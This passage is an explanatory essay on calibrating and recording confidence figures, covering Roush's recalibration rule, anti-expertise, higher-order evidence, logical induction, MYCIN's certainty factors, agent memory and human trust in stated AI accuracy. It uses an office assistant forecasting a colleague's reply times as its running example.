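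Belot objects that this makes arrogance a requirement of rationality. If someone always remains open to changing their mind about a hypothesis, some sequences will mislead them indefinitely. Whenever they begin to settle on one answer, the sequence continues in a way that pushes them back towards the other. Such sequences are typical in the topological sense, yet the person must give a probability of zero to the whole set of sequences on which they fail.

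There are three main replies:

- Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that Belot's topological standard of modesty defeats itself, because it requires extreme opinions in advance about matters such as whether observed frequencies will settle down. They would instead call people modest if new facts can resolve their disputes.
- Elga, and Nielsen and Stewart, proposed probabilities that leave room for doubt about convergence, by relaxing the rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities. Gong et al. reply that these proposals allow someone to become certain of a false hypothesis, which is hardly modest.
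- Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts the argument against people who give every claim an exact probability, but not against those who use ranges.

Cisewski and colleagues have a point, since a set can be topologically large and still have probability zero under ordinary assumptions. But this doesn't help the forecaster with 600 quick answers out of 1,000, who has a bad record now and needs to know what to do about it.

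Dawid suggests treating one's own probabilities like those of a statistical program, which people use only as long as it seems to work. This is simple for the assistant, because its developer can compare its figures with Ana's replies and correct them from outside without incoherence. It is harder for a person who both makes the forecasts and criticises them.

### Roush's rule

Suppose the office manager has often felt 90% sure that somebody would reply on time, but has been right in only 75% of those cases. The manager now feels 90% sure that Ana will reply on time. Roush argues in *Second Guessing* (2009) that the manager should lower their confidence to 75%.

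Let q be the claim that Ana will reply on time, P(q) the manager's confidence in it, and PR an objective probability. The manager's *calibration curve* gives the objective probability of q for each level of confidence x:

$$PR(q \mid P(q) = x) = y$$

Roush derives the rule in four steps:

1. The manager has confidence x, and q has an objective probability of y when the manager has that confidence. So the objective probability of q is y.
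2. By David Lewis's *Principal Principle*, people's confidence in a claim should match what they take its objective probability to be.
3. It follows that $P\big(q \mid P(q) = x \text{ and } PR(q \mid P(q) = x) = y\big) = y$, which Roush calls Cal.
4. People should update by *conditionalization*, which means adopting the probability they previously gave a claim on the condition they have now learned. On learning x and y, the manager should move to y.

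The manager would treat a colleague's 90% the same way, by asking how often that colleague's 90% judgments turn out to be right. The rule can also raise a figure if past judgments were underconfident.

Cal conflicts with a principle that many philosophers have found obvious, *Self-Respect*:

$$P(q \mid P(q) = x) = x$$

Roush accepts Self-Respect when nothing else is relevant, since merely noticing that you are 90% sure gives you no reason to change your mind. You do have a reason if you know that your 90% judgments are often wrong.

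The first premise to test is that a track record gives an objective probability. If 30 of the manager's 40 judgments at 90% confidence came true, the 95% Wilson interval for their true accuracy rate runs from 60% to 86%. Those judgments may also have concerned people less reliable than Ana, which raises the reference class problem again.

Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, extends the rule to cases where people are unsure of their reliability. A pilot calculates that there is enough fuel to reach a more distant airport and is 99% sure. The altimeter then shows 10,500 feet, where lack of oxygen (*hypoxia*) can impair judgment without the pilot noticing. Suppose the pilot now sees a 50% chance that the 99% is reliable and has no idea what the right figure is otherwise. Roush uses 0.5 for the second case, the average of all figures from 0 to 1:

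$$0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.745$$

An initial confidence of 70% would fall only to 60%, and one of 50% wouldn't change. The result depends heavily on the fallback figure. For Ana, the manager can use her overall rate of 78%, which is a better fallback than 50%, and the same calculation then gives 88.5%.

### Does the rule conflict with coherence?

If the manager is certain of being 90% confident, and certain that the record is 75%, Cal requires the manager to be 75% confident. The manager would then need to be both 90% and 75% confident in the same claim. Roush replies that nobody should be perfectly certain of their own degrees of belief, because these are an empirical matter, like the number of people with swine flu. In *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* (2016), Roush adds that even people who are badly wrong about what they believe need not be open to a sure loss.

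A little uncertainty isn't enough to save the rule, however. Let B stand for everything the manager would learn (the 90% and the 75% record together), and suppose the manager is already 99% sure of B. By Cal, q has a probability of 75% if B is true. If B is false, the probability of q is at most 100%. The manager's overall confidence in q can therefore be at most

$$0.99 \times 0.75 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.7525$$

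A coherent manager who accepts Cal can't be 99% sure of B and still be 90% sure of q. Roush is right that the axioms of probability alone allow someone to be 90% sure of q while believing that its objective probability is 75%. But such a person doesn't yet satisfy Cal, so conditionalization won't take them to 75%.

The rule works when the manager doesn't already know the record. Suppose that, before looking, the manager saw a 25% chance that the record was 75% and a 75% chance that it was 95%. The average is 90%, so a confidence of 90% was coherent, and the manager can conditionalize on the record and lower it to 75%. A manager with 90% confidence can coherently give a 75% record a prior chance of at most 40%, and that limit is reached only if the other 60% goes to a perfect record.

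This also explains how Roush's advice fits with Dawid's theorem. Dawid's forecaster has known the record all along, so it gives them no new information. If they still feel 90% sure every morning, it is better to treat that feeling as a reading from a faulty instrument than as a probability. They can then coherently have a raw impression of 90% and a considered probability of 75%.

### Correcting twice

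Anyone who treats raw impressions this way has to keep them apart from corrected figures. Suppose the manager's raw judgments have this record:

| Raw figure | Share that come true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 75% |
| 75% | 65% |
| 65% | 60% |

The assistant stores the manager's 90% confidence figure and a program corrects it to 75%, overwriting the original. The next time the program runs, it finds 75%, looks up the record for raw judgments of 75% and stores 65%. A third run stores 60%. The first correction was accurate, and the other two made the figure 15 points too low.

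Mixing raw and corrected figures also makes the log's success rates misleading. If 65 of 100 raw judgments of 75% came true, and 75 of 100 judgments corrected to 75% came true, the log shows a combined rate of 70%. That rate is too high for the raw judgments and too low for the corrected ones.

Roush makes a similar point about people who can't stop second-guessing themselves. After correcting from 90% to 75%, the manager may ask whether the 75% is reliable. Checking this requires past cases in which the manager first felt 90% sure and then corrected to 75%. Each further correction needs a more specific set of cases, and the manager soon runs out of them and then has no reason to correct again. So the regress that worried Savage usually ends after a step or two.

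People can also switch between the two figures. Elga (2005), in *On Overrating Oneself… and Knowing It*, observes that most people overrate themselves and don't correct for it even after they learn about the bias. They can ease the tension by holding a corrected opinion when they reflect and an uncorrected one the rest of the time. A manager who does this might write 75% in a report and then promise a client a reply as though the figure were 90%.

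### Believing that one is usually wrong

Correcting a confidence figure from 90% to 75% allows for a faculty that is less reliable than it feels. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish such a faculty from an *anti-reliable* one, which tends to be wrong. They argue that nobody can rationally believe that their own present beliefs are anti-reliable.

In the simplest version, someone is an *anti-expert* about a claim if they believe it and it is false, or if they don't believe it and it is true. Suppose the manager believes that Ana will reply on time, and knows that they believe it. If the manager also believes "I am an anti-expert about this", they must believe that she won't reply on time, which contradicts the first belief. If the manager instead knows that they don't believe she will reply on time, believing themselves an anti-expert would require them to believe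 that she will. A similar limit applies to degrees of belief. Someone who knows that they are 90% sure of a claim can give at most a 10% chance to being wrong about it.

Egan and Elga advise people who learn that they have been anti-experts to revise their opinions until they no longer think they are. Roush, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, objects that this leaves them without a reason for the revision, because if they were anti-experts only in the past, they have nothing to correct now, and if they still are, they cannot coherently admit it.

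Distinguishing an impression from a considered belief answers much of this objection. The manager can coherently think, "My first impressions about punctuality are wrong 80% of the time", and so give a 20% probability to whatever the first impression suggests. The impression is the reason for the revision, and the final belief isn't anti-expert.

Some cases are harder because revising the belief changes the facts. Philosophers imagine a brain device that puts people in a certain state exactly when they believe they aren't in it. Reversing the belief doesn't help, because the state reverses too. Ana would be like this if she replied late whenever someone believed she would be prompt, and promptly whenever they didn't. An intermediate probability can sometimes be stable, as 36% was when she reacted strongly to her own figure, but no plain belief can be. Several philosophers, including Conee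 and Sorensen, think that overwhelming evidence that someone is an anti-expert could justify them in believing it, even if this makes their beliefs incoherent. *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (Bommarito 2010) describes cases in which believing this about themselves makes real people more rational. Egan and Elga assume coherence and good self-knowledge, so their argument doesn't exclude such benefits for people who have neither.

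### Higher-order evidence

The altimeter reading is *higher-order evidence*, which bears on whether the pilot has judged the other evidence correctly. It is not evidence about the fuel itself. Philosophers disagree about whether the pilot should become less confident even if the calculation was right.

David Christensen thinks so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he notes that such evidence applies only to the person it concerns. Someone on the ground who made the same calculation from the same readings has no reason to doubt it, but the pilot has to set aside the original evidence to some extent, even though it may be perfectly good.

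Maria Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that any fully general rule can require this. The pilot must respond rationally to evidence of having failed to respond rationally, so the norm of believing what the fuel readings support can conflict with the norm of not trusting a calculation made at this altitude. The pilot could also misapply a rule for choosing between them, and evidence of that would call for another rule. Others go further and argue that the pilot may rationally believe both that there is enough fuel and that the evidence doesn't support this.

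Sophie Horowitz finds the consequences of that combination hard to accept. The pilot would have to regard the belief about the fuel as true but reached by luck. The pilot could also repeat this reasoning, count each belief as proof of its own correctness, and conclude from the apparent record of success that altitude isn't a problem.

Numbers help to locate the disagreement. Suppose 100 doctors who haven't slept for 36 hours each make a diagnosis with 95% confidence, and 60 are right:

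| | Keep 95% | Move to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all 100 doctors | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Brier score, the 60 who were right | 0.0025 | 0.16 |

Moving to 60% is the better policy for the group, but it makes the figures worse for doctors who read the evidence correctly. Paulina Sliwa and Horowitz try to respect both facts by proposing that every doctor should be 60% confident in the diagnosis the evidence actually supports, including doctors who reached a different one. Roush objects that those doctors cannot know which diagnosis that is. This objection defeats the proposal as a rule to follow, but not as an account of which belief the evidence supports. A program that sets figures needs a rule it can follow, and it can use the record of judgments made in similar conditions.

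### Logical induction

Theorists have also designed an algorithm that assigns probabilities to its own probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses uncertainty about mathematical questions whose answers are fixed but have not yet been worked out. The algorithm gives every statement in a formal language a probability and revises it daily, while a slower process proves theorems one by one. For example, it learns to give about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if it has no quick way to predict the digit.

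The design treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 80 cents is a probability of 80%. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy (one that runs in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Calibration follows from this requirement. Suppose the algorithm kept pricing certain statements at 80 cents, and only 60% of them turned out to be true. A trader who sold one share in each would make an average of 20 cents per statement, so the trader's profit would grow without limit, which the requirement forbids. So if the share of true statements among those priced near 80 cents settles at some value, that value must be near 80%. This guarantee is stronger than Dawid's in one respect, because it concerns how many statements are actually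 true, not just what the forecaster expects. But proofs can arrive long after the prices are set. Unless the algorithm learns the answers soon enough, its average error can drift away from zero, although it keeps returning.

The self-trust theorem concerns the algorithm's later probabilities. Roughly, today's probability for a statement, conditional on its price on some later day being above 80 cents, is at least 80%. The information about the later price has to be slightly blurred, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains. An example is the statement "On that day, the price of this statement will be below 50 cents". If the later price is known to be exactly 50 cents, the statement is false and its probability today should be 0, not 50%. With exact information, today's probabilities could therefore be more accurate than the later ones, so it would be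 a mistake to defer to the later ones. Blurring the cutoff removes this advantage.

Both theorems hold only in the limit because the requirement rules out only unlimited profits. A trader may exploit bad prices for a million days, as long as the profits eventually stop growing. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical and its known rates of convergence as poor. A reasoner with a proof of its own eventual calibration would still have to check an 80% estimate it makes today against outcomes.

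## What to keep beside the number, and how the figure is used

Nobody can check Ana's 80% against outcomes or correct it sensibly without a record of where it came from. Some AI researchers have objected to storing certainty as a number at all. In 1983, Cohen and Grinberg proposed in *A Theory of Heuristic Reasoning About Uncertainty* that programs store the reasons for and against a conclusion instead.

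### Endorsements

Cohen and Grinberg's main example is a program that advises investors. An expert attaches 0.6 to the rule that elderly clients have a low tolerance for risk. This might mean that 60% of the elderly people in some sample avoid risk, or that the expert is 60% sure about any one client. Either way, the program can't recover the expert's reasons from the number. It can list the rules that led to its advice, but not the justification for them.

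The missing reasons matter when circumstances change. In a case they describe, a court convicted a man on eyewitness testimony, but the culprit turned out to be another man who looked very like him. The testimony had been convincing because people usually look different from one another, and it stopped being convincing once that assumption failed. A program that had stored only a high number for the testimony could not have connected it with the second man's appearance.

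An *endorsement* is a label that records what kind of evidence or reasoning supports a conclusion, or counts against it. The program ranks the labels. It usually prefers direct evidence to indirect, corroboration to contradiction, and inference to assumption, and it can take a conclusion's strongest endorsement as its certainty. Suppose the program estimates a client's yearly interest income at $35,000, while the client reports $40,000. The estimate depends on an assumed interest rate and the client's figure is direct evidence, so the program has a reason to prefer the client's. In general it has four options:

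- accept a value as good enough for the present purpose;
- go back to an earlier decision if a new purpose needs more accuracy;
- choose the better-endorsed value, or a compromise such as the average;
- carry both values forward and hope that later information settles the matter.

Cohen and Grinberg conclude that calling something certain makes little sense except in relation to a task. For example, a gap of $5,000 is too large to ignore on a tax return, but makes little difference to whether the client is in a high tax bracket.

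### An endorsement record for Ana

They expect each field to need its own labels. For the note that Ana answers morning messages within the hour, the office might use these:

| Label | For or against | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | For | The log contains the time of every reply |
| Corroborated | For | Messages from April to June agree with those from March |
| Fitted | Against | The assistant chose noon after reading the March messages |
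| Weak contrast | Against | Ana is almost as quick in the afternoon |
| Exception | Against | She is often late when she is in a meeting |

The labels help when a client's question arrives during a morning meeting and the morning note (80%) conflicts with the meeting note (50%). With the original values for promising a reply, the assistant asks its user whichever note it follows, so it can leave the conflict unresolved. If breaking the promise would be less embarrassing, the threshold for promising falls to 75%, and only the morning note supports a promise. The "exception" label then gives the assistant a reason to use the meeting note despite its lower figure.

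But reasons still have to be weighed. Suppose the client has marked the question urgent, and Ana tends to answer urgent messages quickly. One reason then favours a prompt reply and another counts against it, and the labels don't show which is stronger. Cohen and Grinberg concede that ranking endorsements takes a lot of knowledge. It is hard, for example, to compare a drunk eyewitness with a dozen respectable but circumstantial reports. But they argue that a program should at least be able to formulate the question.

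A program that has to act also needs an answer, and counting is often the best way to get one. If Ana had answered 10 of 12 urgent messages promptly during meetings, the assistant would have some grounds for promising a reply, although the 95% Wilson interval would run from 55% to 95%. It helps to keep both the reasons and the count, because the assistant can use the reasons to choose which cases to count and then use the count to judge how much the reasons matter.

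### How MYCIN's builders chose their numbers

The medical program MYCIN is a good test of the objection, because its builders published an account of where its certainty factors came from. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of their 1984 book, a few came from published statistics, such as those linking a patient's age to the cause of meningitis. Most of the factors combined probability with the drawbacks and benefits of treatment. One rule gave extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns, partly because it often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics. A reader couldn't tell how much of that rule's number reflected the chance of infection and how much reflected the danger of missing one.

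The numbers also reflected the experts' doubts about the rules themselves. A factor of 0.2 could mean that the evidence raised the probability by a small, fairly precise amount, or that the expert was only 20% sure the link existed. Apart from rules whose conclusions were certain, the factors clustered around 0.8 and 0.2. The builders suggest that 0.8 may have felt less binding than 0.9, while 0.2 was the program's cutoff for taking a conclusion seriously.

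E-mails from 1976 show the cutoff's influence. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, had adjusted various factors to find a scale that worked with the cutoff, and then kept to it. A colleague, Jan Aikins, worried that defining the numbers rigorously would invite disagreement from doctors elsewhere. Yu replied that this was an advantage, because a doctor with contrary data could then challenge a rule.

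In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact values mattered by rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale and rerunning ten meningitis cases. With five intervals, for example, the only positive values left were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
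| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even when every certainty factor was rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1, seven of the ten patients would have received the same treatment. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, a single rule often settled a conclusion, and one drug can cover many organisms. Ten cases is a small sample, however, and finding no changes in treatment among ten cases is compatible with a true rate of change of up to 28%.

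Both sides can use this result. Rough numbers were good enough for MYCIN, which suggests that experts don't need to set them precisely, but also that most of the useful knowledge was in the rules rather than in the numbers attached to them. The result doesn't apply to a figure near a threshold, though. Rounding Ana's 80% to the nearest half would give 100%, and the assistant would then promise every client a reply.

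MYCIN also discarded information to save resources. It originally kept separate totals for belief and disbelief, but from about 1977 it stored only a combined factor. Equally strong evidence for and against a hypothesis then gives 0, the same as no evidence. An office that kept only a combined figure for each colleague couldn't distinguish one whose replies are unpredictable from one it has never written to.

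### Lessons linked to their evidence

Recent work on AI agents tests the related idea of keeping the original evidence where the agent can consult it. Many agents turn past tasks into short written lessons. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to a summary of the task it came from and to the full record of what the agent did. The agent receives all the lessons at the start and is instructed to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed task or conflicts with another lesson, or when an action fails.

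They compared this with giving the agent the same lessons without the sources. The tests used eight sets of simulated tasks, with three trials each, covering household chores, science experiments, crafting in Minecraft, customer service and everyday apps. They counted a task as one the agent could already do if it succeeded in at least two of three runs without memory.

| | No memory | Lessons alone | Lessons with sources |
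|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| Failures on tasks the agent could already do | 9.7% | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| Gain on tasks it couldn't do, compared with a rerun | – | 27 points | 35 points |

The 9.7% comes from rerunning the agent without memory, so its failures on tasks it had once solved were often due to chance. Some lessons did cause failures, though. According to one lesson from a household task, the job was finished once an object was beside a lit lamp. The agent's record of the earlier task contradicted this, but an agent given only the lesson followed it and failed.

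A language model classified the failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. It attributed 26 failures to wrong or misapplied lessons when the agent had only the lessons, and 13 when the agent also had the sources. The sources made each task about 1.17 times as expensive.

Some of the improvement may come from the instruction to check, because the agent with lessons alone didn't receive it. In the simulated worlds controlled by text commands, WikiTrace did better even in runs where the agent opened no source, and the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons in those runs. A link also doesn't verify a lesson. Lee and colleagues note that the summary of why a task failed may itself be wrong, and a single past task can't establish a hit rate.

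### Keeping the cost of an error separate

MYCIN's *Pseudomonas* rule combined the chance of an infection with the harm of missing it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* argues for separating the two. In its example, an agent stored a customer's address sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. The agent might reasonably use the address for routine printed documents without checking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable.

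Some invented costs show how this works. Suppose there really is a 28% chance that the address is wrong, a check costs $1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and refusing to ship costs $10. These are the expected costs if the agent acts sensibly on whatever a check reveals:

| Loss if the parcel goes astray | Ship now | Check first | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | **$1.40** | $2.40 | $10.00 |
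| $100 | $28.00 | **$7.04** | $10.00 |
| $500 | $140.00 | $11.00 | **$10.00** |

The $7.04 consists of $1 for the check, $2.80 for wrong addresses it misses and $3.24 for refusing when it reports a problem. For the $5 parcel, the agent should ship whatever the check reports, so the check wastes a dollar. For the $500 parcel, even a favourable check leaves a 4% chance of a wrong address and an expected loss of about $21, so the agent should refuse without checking. The stored confidence is the same in all three rows, so no threshold on confidence alone could give the right decision each time.

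The calculation needs a realistic chance of error, which the 0.72 might not provide. In the paper's tests, raw memory confidence had a calibration error of 0.319, compared with 0.082 for the system's calibrated estimates.

The researchers then tested the whole method on 640 simulated tasks, three times each. Their system and a simpler one with the same information both blocked every harmful action attributable to a bad memory and allowed every safe one, but their system spent 33.9% less on checks. In another test, the researchers changed only the size of the loss, and their system checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases.

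Results were weaker in a second environment, where the researchers transferred only part of the system. The partial system let through harmful actions in 7.9% of cases and completed 28% of tasks, compared with 35.5% completed by an agent that never checked. Even in the first environment, 7% of all tasks ended in harm, counting errors in planning. The method also needs someone to set the losses, and a wrong loss can be as damaging as a wrong probability, though keeping losses and probabilities separate lets the office correct one without changing the other.

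### Storing the figure or recomputing it

An assistant can save "80%" and reuse it, or keep the outcomes and calculate a new figure each time. Recalculating picks up recent changes in Ana's behaviour and lets the office change a definition. If someone decides that automatic replies shouldn't count, the assistant can recount from the individual outcomes, which it couldn't do from the percentage alone.

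Storage is rarely a problem for data this simple. An entry with the time of a message, Ana's calendar status and the delay before her reply takes less than 100 bytes, so 800 messages a year would need under 80 kilobytes. Full e-mails, screenshots or transcripts of an agent's work take far more space, and rereading them with a language model takes time and money.

Privacy is a stronger reason to discard the outcomes. A log of reply times can reveal when Ana sleeps, takes holidays or sees a doctor, even if it contains no message text. The office could instead keep monthly counts, split by whether she was free or in a meeting, and delete the individual entries. The assistant could still update its figures and detect a slow decline, but it could no longer test "before eleven" on old messages. A count such as "0 of 1 on 14 May, in a meeting" can still expose a single event, so the office should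 merge small groups.

If the assistant overwrites the old figure each time it recomputes, nobody can later check whether its forecasts were calibrated, because testing calibration requires the figure from before the outcome. The assistant should save the figure it used for each decision, with the date, even if it calculates a new one the next day.

### How people respond to a stated accuracy

A careful record is of limited use if its reader misjudges the figure. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again. After each guess, people saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some learned nothing about the model's accuracy, while others learned that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Everyone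 saw the same predictions and, after 20 of the 40 tasks, learned that the model had been right 80% of the time so far.

Before this feedback, people followed the model more often if its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. After the feedback, it explained only 1.4%. A 10-cent bonus for each right answer made no significant difference.

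In a second experiment, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. This figure still affected people who saw the model get all of its first 20 predictions right, but had no significant effect on those who saw it get only 11 right. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap, 50% versus 90%, and the stated figure had an effect even after a poor start. Yin and colleagues also found that observed accuracy affected trust whichever figure people had been given.

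It is sensible to stop trusting the 90% figure after 11 right answers out of 20, because a model that is right 90% of the time would score that low in fewer than one in 10,000 such samples. But it would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time, so an observed 80% is only weak evidence against a stated 90%. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, warn that people may rely too heavily on such small samples. They repeated the dating task with a confidence score for each prediction. The scores affected how likely people thought the model was to be right, but did not reliably affect whether they followed it. Stated and observed accuracy influenced that more.

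People also have trouble noticing when confidence scores are wrong. In Li, Yang and colleagues' *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time:

| Average confidence shown | People who recognised the miscalibration | Advice adopted | Improvement in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
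| 60% (too low) | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | – | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |

In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on each answer. About three quarters of them then recognised the miscalibration, but they also lost trust in the AI's predictions and did no better overall. An office that knows its assistant's figures are too high should therefore correct the figures before showing them, instead of adding a warning.

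Even accurate information may not improve decisions much. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 37% to only 50%, and adding explanations did not raise it further. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), displaying the AI's confidence made people less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject right advice, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

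Feedback on outcomes has a clearer effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the consistently right model 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%.

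These experiments used puzzles, photographs and dating profiles, so people may behave differently when a client is waiting. The experiments still give the office a good reason to show its staff both the percentage and what happened after earlier predictions about Ana.

### A complete record for Ana

On 1 July, the assistant could replace "80%" with this record:

| Field | Entry | Earlier failure it guards against |
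|---|---|---|
| Condition and prediction | A message arrives before noon, office time; Ana replies personally within 60 minutes | Two people counting different things |
| Scope | Ordinary working days in her present job | Using the figure on holidays or after she changes jobs |
| Origin | The assistant chose this wording on 31 March after reading that month's messages; number of alternatives unknown | Mistaking a fitted pattern for a tested one |
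| Discovery count | 16 of 20, March | Treating the original cases as new evidence |
| Held-out count | 80 of 100, April to June; 95% interval 71% to 87% | Hiding how little evidence there is |
| Choice of cases | Every message that met the condition | Counting only the mornings somebody asked about |
| Base rate | 156 of 200 at any time of day (78%) | Keeping a condition that adds almost nothing |
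| Known exception | 126 of 140 when free, 30 of 60 in meetings, at any time of day | Missing a change in her schedule |
| Raw figure | 80%, from the March count | Correcting a figure that is already corrected |
| Corrected figure | 79%, from the held-out count with Laplace smoothing | Confusing the estimate with the original claim |
| Use during the test | Ana hadn't seen the note and nobody had acted on it | Overlooking the effect of the prediction on her behaviour |
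| Next review | 1 October, using messages from July to September | Relying on an old figure after her habits change |

The record doesn't include the harm a broken promise would do, because that depends on the client and the request. The assistant considers that harm together with the probability when it has to decide.

With only the 80% figure, the assistant would ask its user about every promise under the original values. With the full record, it could make the promise on a free morning, when 90% is above the 86% threshold, and ask when there is a meeting, when 50% is well below it. But the 90% is close to the threshold, and its interval runs from 84% to 94%. That figure also needs a fresh test if the assistant thought of using the calendar only after reading the messages from April to June. Once the assistant starts making promises, the entry about use must change too, because Ana may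 hear of them.

Twelve fields are a lot for a note that the office uses twice a year. If the office keeps the individual outcomes, it can recalculate the counts, the base rate and the corrected figure later. It can't reliably reconstruct when the assistant chose the wording, which messages the assistant had read by then, or whether anyone was already acting on the note, so the assistant should record those at the time.
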